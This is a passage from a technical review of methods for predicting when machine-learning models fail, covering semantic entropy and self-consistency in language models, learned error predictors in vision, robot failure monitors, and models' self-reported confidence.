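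The grouping step can go wrong. One model, asked when a television service was launched, answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful. Some successors, such as Kernel Language Entropy, measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several of these successors and rates their computing requirements as medium, the same as semantic entropy's.

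Results from newer tests of semantic entropy vary widely. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.752 on DROP (a reading test that involves arithmetic), 0.708 on trivia questions, and 0.503 on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). The GSM8K result probably reflects difficulty grouping long worked solutions, since SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers without grouping them, scored 0.790 on the same problems. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors, reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 before instruction tuning and 0.51 after it. Instruction tuning can't fully explain the uneven results, because the models Farquhar and colleagues tested were also instruction-tuned.

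On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses limit how well any such score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. If it reliably gets some questions right and guesses evenly on the rest, then 18.1% of its answers are reliable and 20.5% are lucky guesses, so more than half of its right answers are luck. The score can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so it ranks a lucky guess above an error only half the time. Althoubi calculates that the AUROC cannot exceed 0.735 under these assumptions. The observed 0.605 for agreement is well below that limit, but less poor than it looks against a perfect score of 1.

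### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement among a model's answers shows that they are consistent, but they can still all be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only arbitrary errors, such as naming one drug target in some samples and another in others. They warned that their method doesn't help when a model has learned something false and repeats it.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. The default answer is the one the model gives when it always chooses the most likely token. All other errors are inconsistent. They tested each error detector separately on the two kinds of error, each mixed with correct answers, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science).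 One of the detectors was a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activations.

| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
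| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy did best of the three untrained methods on inconsistent errors and worst on self-consistent ones. Much of this gap follows from how semantic entropy is defined. An error on which all samples agree has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can at best tie with it. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it can't exceed 0.5 if entropy is computed from the same samples used to classify the errors. The few results slightly above 0.5 presumably come from using different samples or output probabilities. The other detectors' drops are more informative because those detectors don't measure agreement.

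Tan and colleagues found, in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Agreement could therefore become a worse failure predictor as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 300 errors and a larger one makes 120, and 60 of each model's errors are self-consistent. If the AUROC is 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones, the overall figure falls from 0.81 for the small model to 0.68 for the larger one.

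The same weakness appears on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, where *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers had slightly higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 compared with 0.060), but the values for the two groups overlapped too much for the score to be useful.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 answers that students on a graduate course had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. On GPQA-Diamond, the majority answer of the full GPT-4.1 was wrong 52% of the time. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its 50 samples agreed, but the majority answer was still wrong in 48% of those cases. Abstaining on the other 23% would have lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, abstaining below the same threshold would have lowered the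 error rate from 48% to 36%, with 62% of cases still answered. Some GPQA questions have faulty answer keys, which inflates these error rates.

Claude models showed a similar pattern in a much smaller test with 48 questions. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, was wrong on 36% of the questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In multiple-choice tests, part of the agreement between repeated answers is on the option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of questions. The test had only 48 questions, so the drop in accuracy is uncertain. But shuffling the options between samples would be an easy precaution, because a model that kept choosing the same letter would then give visibly different answers.

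Drawing more samples doesn't help with a self-consistent error. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time will give it in about 8 of 10 samples and about 800 of 1,000. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers such fixed preferences explain. They estimated a model's preferences for each question from some runs, simulated independent draws, and compared the result with a run they had left out. For five openly available models, the simulation reproduced almost all of the agreement. For the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's data, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The rest may simply reflect differences between runs, since each student wrote their own prompt.

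### How common these errors are

The share of errors that a model repeats depends heavily on the model and on what counts as a repeat. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled only three answers per question and studied the questions on which all three were wrong. They call the error a "Ghost" if at least two of the answers match and "Flickering" if all three differ. By this loose definition, Ghosts made up 59–77% of errors for Qwen2.5 7B, 62–67% for Llama 3.1 8B and 65–77% for LLaDA, but only 16–30% for Dream. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right.

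These shares came from matching words. When the researchers counted two answers as the same only if each implied the other, the shares fell to 23–42% for Qwen, 37–56% for Llama, 20–44% for LLaDA and 7–20% for Dream. Labels based on only three samples are also noisy. About a fifth of the errors the researchers rechecked with 18 samples changed type.

The same question can produce a repeated error in one model and scattered errors in another. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Both models failed on 347 of their 600 shared questions. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of those 347, and Dream repeated its own on only 67 of those 248. Some of this difference may come from how randomly each model's software samples, which the researchers could not equalize, rather than from what the models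 have learned.

Disagreement among the three answers had an AUROC of 0.80–0.96 for Flickering errors and 0.34–0.55 for Ghosts. Darshan and colleagues recognized that this comparison was nearly circular, because they had used agreement to define the two groups. They therefore kept the groups but measured how much the wording or meaning of the full responses varied. The gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. In a stricter check on LLaDA, they used nine samples to label the errors and nine others to detect them. When they scored variation in meaning, the average gap was 0.29 on one question set, 0.08 on another and only 0.02 on the third. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect even without the circularity, but the difference is much smaller than in the first comparison.

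Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers rarer but more similar to each other. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, so each model's parameters were the same in both conditions. He measured how often two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question matched. On one set of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, and in all nine that he could restrict to questions the model repeatedly got wrong in both conditions. But reasoning cut the share of questions on which most samples were wrong from 37% to 14%. Agreement between answers remained a useful predictor, though a slightly weaker one. For the smaller model, its AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without on the mathematics set, and 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869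 without on the other benchmarks.

### Repairs and their costs

One proposed fix tests how firmly the model's parameters support an answer. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, suggest that a model learns most facts from many varied examples, so small disturbances hardly affect them, while a confidently repeated error comes from a few memorized patterns. Their method treats the model's answer as correct and computes the gradient, which shows how the parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. It then adds random noise to the numerical form of the question and computes the gradient again. The score is high when the first gradient is large and the second points in a different direction.

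To build a test set of errors that the model repeats, the researchers sampled five answers per question and kept the questions with highly consistent answers. On this set, the method had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The advantage ranged from 0.01 on one set of trivia questions to 0.19 on one set of reading questions. On the full question sets, the method outperformed every competing method in all 12 comparisons when the researchers marked answers by similarity of meaning, but in only 6 of the 12 when they marked them by shared words.

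The method needs access to the model's parameters, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface, and computing gradients takes longer than running the model normally. It looks for a named person, place or thing in the answer, so it doesn't suit code or abstract reasoning. It may also flag true but rare facts, because a model may have memorized these from only a few examples too.

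Tong and colleagues alter the question instead. Their method finds the phrase with the most influence on the answer, removes it, and measures how the model's preferences change. In their example, a model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model picks him, possibly because it associates him strongly with the record label. Removing a misleading phrase like this often shifts the model from a wrong answer to the right one, whereas removing the decisive clue from a question it answered correctly tends to leave it with no clear preference.

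A classifier trained on these changes had an AUROC of 0.949 on TriviaQA and 0.919 on DROP, but only 0.747 on GSM8K. Semantic entropy scored much lower on all three, though it is at a disadvantage because it uses no labelled examples. The full procedure runs the model many times per question, but a faster version that tests only the most promising phrases did almost as well. The method also needs an alternative answer to compare with the model's own.

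Tong and colleagues argue that the method works best when the model has the relevant knowledge but a phrase in the question distracts it. Their own figures fit this poorly, because the method did best on TriviaQA, where they attribute only 11% of the errors to distraction and 48% to false knowledge.

A different model can supply information that the base model lacks. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) replaces ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models of similar size. The paper presents its score as the sum of two parts, one for how much the model's answers differ from each other and one for how much more they differ from the other models' answers. The first part cancels out in the sum, so the score is the average difference between the model's answers and those of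 the whole group.

With the same number of answers, this raised the AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. For two older commercial models on short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 (GPT-4o) and from 0.53 to 0.58 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), though 0.58 is still close to chance. The gains were small on questions with many acceptable answers, because models can give different answers without being wrong. On TruthfulQA, accuracy at 80% coverage even fell from 75% to 73%.

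The comparison fails when the models make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 14B were also self-consistent errors of Llama 3.1 70B. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50–71% of cases, compared with the 27–38% he would expect by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar figure of 60% from a study of more than 350 language models. Ding's percentages are higher than Tan's partly because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, with just three wrong options to choose from, while Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model answered correctly.

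Tan and colleagues run the second model on the question and the first model's answer, then apply a probe to its activations. They take a weighted average of this probe's output and that of a probe on the first model. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained on the same question set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained on the other set. The method requires labelled answers, access to both models' activations, and the compute to run the second model.

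Larger second models improved the prediction much more than small ones. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to between 0.836 and 0.845, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the AUROC was 0.869 and the best weight for the 7B model's own probe was zero, so the prediction used only the text of the 7B model's answer and nothing else from that model.

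## A second model trained on the first model's errors

A developer can also train a second model specifically to recognize the base model's errors. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Run the base model on labelled cases that it did not see in training.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Train the second model to predict the mark. Its input can be the original case, the base model's output or internal features, or a mixture of these.
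4. Use further labelled cases to choose a threshold for raising an alarm.

Researchers have applied this recipe to language models too, but much of its early history lies in computer vision.

The first step requires new cases because a large network makes few errors on its own training data. Suppose a network gets 99.9% of its 50,000 training images right but only 90% of new ones. The training images then provide 50 errors, while 5,000 new images provide 500. The 50 errors are also unusual. The network got these images wrong even after training on the right answers, so many of them are probably mislabelled or very odd. About 5,000 other training images are marked "right" only because the network has memorized them, and it would have got them wrong if they had been new. A second model trained on these marks will predict that the network gets many hard images right.

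The problem is smaller for a base model that is too simple to memorize its training data. A linear classifier fitted to curved data, for example, makes the same sort of error on its training data and on new data. In *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) train their error predictor, Risk Advisor, on the base model's own training set.

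### Early error predictors in computer vision

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, predicted failure from the raw image alone. Their predictor, ALERT, computes 14 general descriptions of an image, such as its colours, textures and edges. From these it predicts how well the base system will do, for instance what share of the pixels it will label correctly. ALERT doesn't need to run the base system, so a robot can save computing time by skipping bad video frames. On images from a ground robot, it flagged frames with strong shadows or bad exposure. Four kinds of vision system were more accurate when they answered only on images that ALERT rated as reliable.

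Zhang and colleagues also considered why the same information couldn't simply improve the base system. One reason is that when a question has many possible answers, as in labelling an image, finding an error doesn't reveal the right answer. Another is that the system may work on small patches, which makes it hard to build in a description of the whole image. They claimed less for yes/no questions, where ALERT can detect that a black-and-white photograph gives no basis for judging whether an object is red, but can't detect that the answer given is wrong.

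Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (*Introspective Perception*, 2016) connected an error predictor to a drone that flew through a forest using one forward camera. The base system estimated depth from the video and judged which of 78 short flight paths would end in a collision. The error predictor took single frames and the motion between frames as input, and predicted the share of paths the base system would judge correctly. To score the base system's judgements without human labelling, the researchers recorded the same flights with a stereo camera and treated its depth map as the truth. When the failure score passed 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds, without turning.

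With these warnings, the drone flew over 1,000 metres on average without crashing, significantly farther than without them. However, the flights don't show how much of the improvement came from the warnings and how much from the manoeuvres, because a system that estimates depth from its own motion may benefit from a sideways move at any moment. The clearest evidence for the second model comes from recorded images. For one poor depth estimator, the estimator's own confidence ranked errors little better than chance, while the second model ranked them far better.

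In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) predicted errors in separate parts of an image. Their base networks label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, and a connected patch with one label is called a segment. For each segment, the researchers computed 15 measures, such as its size and the average entropy in its interior and along its edge. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, used these measures and the predicted label to predict whether the segment overlapped any real object of that kind. On 500 street scenes, the regression had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.779 for average entropy alone.

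The more accurate of two base networks produced 45,194 segments, of which 11,331 matched nothing real. The predictor flagged 6,851 of these, or 60%. Its accuracy of 81.9% implies that it also wrongly flagged about 3,700 real segments. For the weaker network, it flagged 85% of the false segments, although its AUROC was slightly lower (0.868). This is probably because false segments made up 42% of the weaker network's output and 25% of the better one's, so more of them had a predicted risk above the cut-off.

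The method rates only segments the network has produced, so a pedestrian the network missed completely has no segment to rate. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), the follow-up that named the method MetaSeg, also addresses missed objects.

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a second model, ConfidNet, to predict the probability that the base model gave to the true category, called the true-class probability, instead of whether the base model was right. Right-or-wrong marks carry little information when nearly all of them are "right". If a classifier gives cat 60%, dog 30% and fox 10% for a picture of a dog, the maximum probability is 60% but the true-class probability is 30%. The classifier's label must be right if the true-class probability is above 50%, and wrong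 if it is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of categories. The true category of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates the true-class probability from the base model's internal features.

With two categories, ConfidNet can improve the ranking only if the base model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the larger probability *p* is correct, the expected true-class probability is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 0.52 when *p* is 60% and 0.82 when *p* is 90%. It rises with *p*, so it ranks the cases in the same order as *p*.

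ConfidNet ranked errors better than the maximum probability did on all six combinations of network and data set, but AUROC rose by less than 0.01 each time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it rose from 0.915 to 0.921. Corbière and colleagues preferred the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are real as the detector catches more of the errors. For the simplest network, which read handwritten digits, this area rose from 0.377 to 0.574. On the data sets other than handwritten digits, it rose by only 0.02 to 0.05.

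Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the base model's own training set, which worked better in five of six tests than holding out 10% of the data. On handwritten digits, the base models were over 97% accurate on both sets, so the small held-out set did not supply more errors. The exception was CIFAR-100, where held-out images gave a very slightly better predictor. The base model was right on 95.6% of training images there but only 66.0% of held-out ones. The graded target also helps somewhat with the shortage of errors. On CIFAR-10, replacing it with right-or-wrong labels lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.499 to 0.480, still above the 0.454 achieved with the maximum probability. Training on the base model's own data is therefore a disadvantage but can still work, and holding out data is worthwhile only if the held-out set contains enough errors.

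Later benchmarks found no reliable gain over the maximum probability. Besides the result from Jaeger and colleagues above, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* found that none of the advanced methods it tested consistently beat this score across medical data sets.

### Learning from slightly altered images

Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, looked for better material to train the second model on. They call the base model the mentee and the second model the mentor. The mentor receives the same image as the mentee and outputs both a prediction of whether the mentee will be right and an imitation of the mentee's scores for every category. Leaving out the imitation lowered the mentor's accuracy from 64.9% to 59.3% in one CIFAR-10 test. All the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%.

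Han and Zhang trained mentors on the mentee's errors on three kinds of image: ordinary images, images with added noise or other mild distortions, and images that an attack had altered slightly to cause an error. The mentors trained on attacked images did best on average across all three kinds, but only when the alterations were small. On CIFAR-10, the mentor's average accuracy was 74.3% when the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, but 49.7%, no better than guessing, when the limit was 8/255.

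Han and Zhang's explanation is that slightly altered images lie close to the boundaries between the mentee's categories, so they reveal the most about where those boundaries are. Attacks also relieve the shortage of errors to train on. For one mentee, there were 151 errors for training from ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 1,613 from attacked ones. The number of errors can't be the whole explanation, because stronger attacks cause even more errors but produce worse mentors.

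Their final design, SuperMentor, is an image network called a vision transformer, trained on images altered slightly to fool a classifier. An early version of the paper reported 78% accuracy. The later version, presented at ICML 2025, also tests stronger distortions and reports 70.4% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. A cut-off on the maximum probability scored 65.1%, and ConfidNet scored 59.3%.

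Some of this lead may come from how the test was set up. Four of the nine sources of error were attacks, including the one used to train SuperMentor, while ConfidNet and the other trained rivals had learned from ordinary images. The maximum-probability method used a fixed cut-off, so a badly placed cut-off would lower its score even if it ranked the images well. The transformer is also a better classifier than the ResNet50 mentee (81% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76%), so SuperMentor may partly work out the right label and predict an error when the mentee is likely to miss it. The seven baselines don't include the simpler method of having the transformer label each image and checking whether its label matches the mentee's.

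Totakura and Chakraborty (2026), in *MetaErr*, follow the basic recipe closely. They deliberately trained a weak base model, marked its answers on held-out images, and trained a second network to predict the marks from the images alone. They then measured the base model's accuracy at different levels of coverage. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Coverage | Maximum probability | MetaErr | Both combined | Highest possible |
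|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.3% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 90.9% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 80.1% |
| 90% | 70.2% | 71.2% | 72.2% | 71.2% |

The last column shows the accuracy of the oracle described earlier, for a base model that is right 64.1% of the time. At 70% coverage, for example, it is 64.1/70, or 91.5%. MetaErr practically equals this limit, which would mean that it ranks almost every right answer ahead of every wrong one without looking at the answers. The combined score exceeds the limit, which is impossible. On the other two data sets, MetaErr again matches the limit, and two competing methods exceed it in places. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the evaluation, such as the correct labels leaking into the ranking, so these results can't be used as evidence that the recipe works.

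### Robots and failures some steps ahead

A robot usually fails over many steps, so a useful monitor has to give a warning while someone can still intervene. The base model is a *policy*, a network that turns camera images into movements. Training a second model on the policy's failures is often impractical, because a failing robot can damage itself or its surroundings, and because it can fail in too many ways.

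*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FIPER, a monitor that needs only successful runs. It combines two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera image is. One network with random, fixed parameters produces meaningless outputs, and a second network learns to reproduce them on images from successful runs. The two networks' outputs differ more when an image is unfamiliar.

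The second signal measures how uncertain the policy is. FIPER samples many possible plans for the next few movements and computes their entropy. Römer and colleagues chose entropy over variance because a robot may have several good options. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance is large even though each plan may be sound. Entropy stays fairly low when the plans form a few tight groups and rises when they scatter.

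FIPER adds up each signal over a short period and raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds so that a chosen share of successful runs, say 95%, stays below them from start to finish. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but can miss failures in which only one exceeds its threshold. The Sentinel monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) raises an alarm when either of its two detectors flags a run. If each detector wrongly flags 10% of successful runs, a monitor that requires both will wrongly flag at most 10%, while one that accepts either can wrongly flag up to 20%. Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

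*ActProbe* (2026) trains a network to estimate the probability of failure at each step from the policy's planned movements alone. The network raised alarms before failures became visible, and on new tasks its early-detection AUROC was 9% higher than that of competing monitors.

A robot monitor can get a high score merely by reacting to elapsed time. Researchers often stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failing run continue to the time limit. A run that is still going after the usual time for success is then probably a failure. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested this by replacing FIPER's signals with a clock that uses no sensor data at all. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone:

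| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER, on runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. The last column removes the clock's advantage by comparing runs at the same moment, when a clock can only score 0.5. FIPER scores much lower in this comparison than over full runs. It still beats chance on Sorting and Stacking, but on PushT it did not reliably beat chance at this moment or any later one that the researchers checked.

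FIPER warns earlier than the clock. Li and colleagues also computed a time-weighted accuracy, which gives a monitor less credit the later it catches a failure. FIPER scored higher than the clock on every task, and by a clear margin on Stacking and Pretzel. On PushT, the difference between FIPER's two scores implies that its alarms in failed runs came about a third of the way to the time limit on average, while the clock's came almost nine-tenths of the way. But FIPER also raised an alarm in 56% of successful PushT runs, compared with 6% for the clock, so stopping the robot at every FIPER alarm would lose more than half of the successes.

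To check that the stopping rule was responsible, Li and colleagues ran 816 new episodes with another policy, GR00T N1.7, and changed only that rule. The clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965. The same problem appears in 21 of 25 published collections of robot runs, where run length alone could give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.76. In a further 1,248 episodes, adding camera images to data on the robot's state and actions raised AUROC by only 0.0035, well below the 0.02 target they had set. They conclude that no one has yet shown that such monitors give useful early warning.

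Mahato and Ren (2026) found in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that a predictor can also discriminate well and still raise frequent false alarms. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate of a policy called OpenVLA from 57% to 17%. They then trained a probe on the policy's internal activations to recognize the steps just before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972, but the training and test runs shared the same tasks and starting positions. The steps before a failure also tend to come late in a run, so a predictor that used only elapsed time might have scored well too. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

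At the threshold Mahato and Ren chose, the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on undisturbed images. Some of these may have been justified, because the policy also failed in 43% of undisturbed runs. The warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps, so counting steps makes them seem rare, but a person supervising the robot would still have to respond about three times per run.

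Another approach is to simulate what happens next. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses a *world model*, a network that learns how camera images change as a vehicle moves. It compresses recent images into short lists of numbers and predicts the lists for the following frames. A separate evaluator judges whether the predicted frames are safe, and a calibration step turns its score into a probability, such as the chance that a small racing car stays on the track for the next *k* frames. On longer forecasts, this method worked better than a single network that predicted safety directly from past images.

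Forecast errors accumulate in this design, so after many steps the predicted frames may no longer resemble the real images the evaluator was trained on. The evaluator can then predict danger where there is none. Mao and colleagues reduce these false alarms by adjusting the evaluator to the predicted frames during use, without new labels. They also found that calibrated probabilities were easier to predict over long periods than a definite "safe" or "unsafe" label.

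### Shared blind spots and the second model's own errors

Two networks trained on the same data often misclassify the same images. Han and Zhang took mentors trained on the errors of one type of network and tested them on the errors of another. Across 324 mentors, accuracy generally fell only slightly. A developer may therefore be able to reuse an error predictor after replacing the base model. But the result also suggests that a second model trained on the same data will misclassify many of the same images.

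Han and Zhang argue that their mentors and mentees have different weaknesses, citing some sample images in which the two networks respond to different regions. A few images are weak evidence for this, and different types of network make similar errors, which suggests that they share weaknesses. The attacks in Han and Zhang's tests targeted only the mentee. An attacker who knew about the mentor could try to alter an image so that the mentee mislabels it and the mentor approves the label.

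Gaps in the training data can also make the second model's predictions unreliable. If neither model was trained on images taken in snow, the second has no data on how often the first fails there, and it may still predict a low risk. The drone's error predictor did flag open ground, which was new to it, but the basic method doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar conditions will be flagged.

Lahoti and colleagues address this by also measuring the second model's own uncertainty. Their starting point is Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain the right answer can be once the base model has given its own:

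uncertainty about the answer ≤ uncertainty about whether the model is wrong + *P*(wrong) × log₂(*K* − 1)

Here uncertainty is entropy measured in bits, and *K* is again the number of categories. With two categories the last term is zero, because knowing that a yes/no answer is wrong also reveals the right one. With ten categories and a 20% chance of error, the limit is 0.72 + 0.63 = 1.35 bits, where the 0.63 comes from not knowing which other category is right. Lahoti and colleagues use the inequality to justify combining the second model's predicted chance of error with its uncertainty about that prediction.

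Risk Advisor trains several sets of decision trees to predict the base model's errors and compares their predictions. As with an ensemble of classifiers, agreement on a 50% chance of error suggests noisy data, so the system should abstain. Disagreement suggests a lack of training data, so the developer should collect more. If the sets agree that errors are likely, the base model is probably too simple for that region of inputs, and a larger one may help. This scheme can still fail if all the sets extend the same wrong pattern into a region without training data, since they will then agree despite the lack of data.

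An operator also has to check the second model after installing it. People find false alarms when they review the flagged cases, but missed errors are among the accepted answers, which nobody checks. The only direct way to find them is to review a random sample of those answers, which takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If 0.45% of accepted answers are wrong, as in the earlier example of a detector facing rare failures, reviewers who check 1,000 will find only four or five errors. The operator also has to repeat the review whenever the developer updates the base model, because the old marks describe the previous model's errors.

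## Asking a language model how sure it is

Anyone can also ask a language model how likely it is to be right, with no second model and often no labelled cases. Researchers have done this in three ways:

| Measure | When | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | After the answer | "Who was the first president of the United States?", with the proposed answer "George Washington" and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" | The probability the model gives to "(A)" |
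| P(IK), short for "I know" | Before any answer | "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" | 18%, from an extra output trained for this purpose |
| Stated confidence | Usually with the answer | "What is 877 + 47?" | "924", then "Confidence: 59%" |

P(True) requires access to the model's output probabilities, and P(IK) requires access to the model itself. Stated confidence is ordinary text, so it works with any chatbot. The example in the last row comes from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), which showed the model the format by listing several sums with answers and percentages in the prompt.

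### Judging an answer already given

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic studied P(True) and P(IK) in four models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They nearly always used versions trained only to predict text.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tested models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed lettered options and the model only had to name a letter, the largest models were well calibrated, even on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. It was worse when the model had to write out the text of an option. Both calibration and accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely,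 and 20 solved examples did not help. To answer these questions, a model must judge whether each option is right rather than just compare the options with each other.

The researchers therefore asked the models about one answer at a time. When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

The models had more trouble judging their own answers. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Models of every size could separate right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from smaller models than when they were their own. This makes sense because a model tends to produce answers it already rates as plausible. Adding 20 solved examples mainly improved calibration and did much less to help the models separate right answers from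 wrong ones.

Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short questions, but less on code and worked mathematics. Some of this gain probably comes from seeing how far the samples agree, which is the same signal that semantic entropy uses. P(True), which Tan and colleagues also tested, shares some of that signal's weakness when the model repeats the same wrong answer.

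Kadavath and colleagues also measured accuracy among the answers with a P(True) above 50%. It was well above the overall accuracy, and the gap grew with model size, which they took as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. But the gap can grow even if checking stays the same. If a check accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right 10% of the time will be right on 23% of the accepted answers, a gain of 13 percentage points. A model that is right 50% of the time will be right on 73% of them, a gain of 23 points. The widening gap is therefore weak evidence that the larger models were better at checking, though they probably were, since most other measures of self-judgement also improved with size.

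The researchers also briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling with the same value, 2.5, largely corrected this on three tests.

### Forecasting before answering

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and marked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label from the question alone. P(IK) therefore predicts the share of sampled answers that will be right, which is slightly different from knowledge. For example, a model asked to name any non-prime number between 1 and 100 would be right about three-quarters of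 the time by picking at random.

After training on trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. They transferred unevenly to other tasks. In the table, a question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right:

| Test | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on the first four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
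| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

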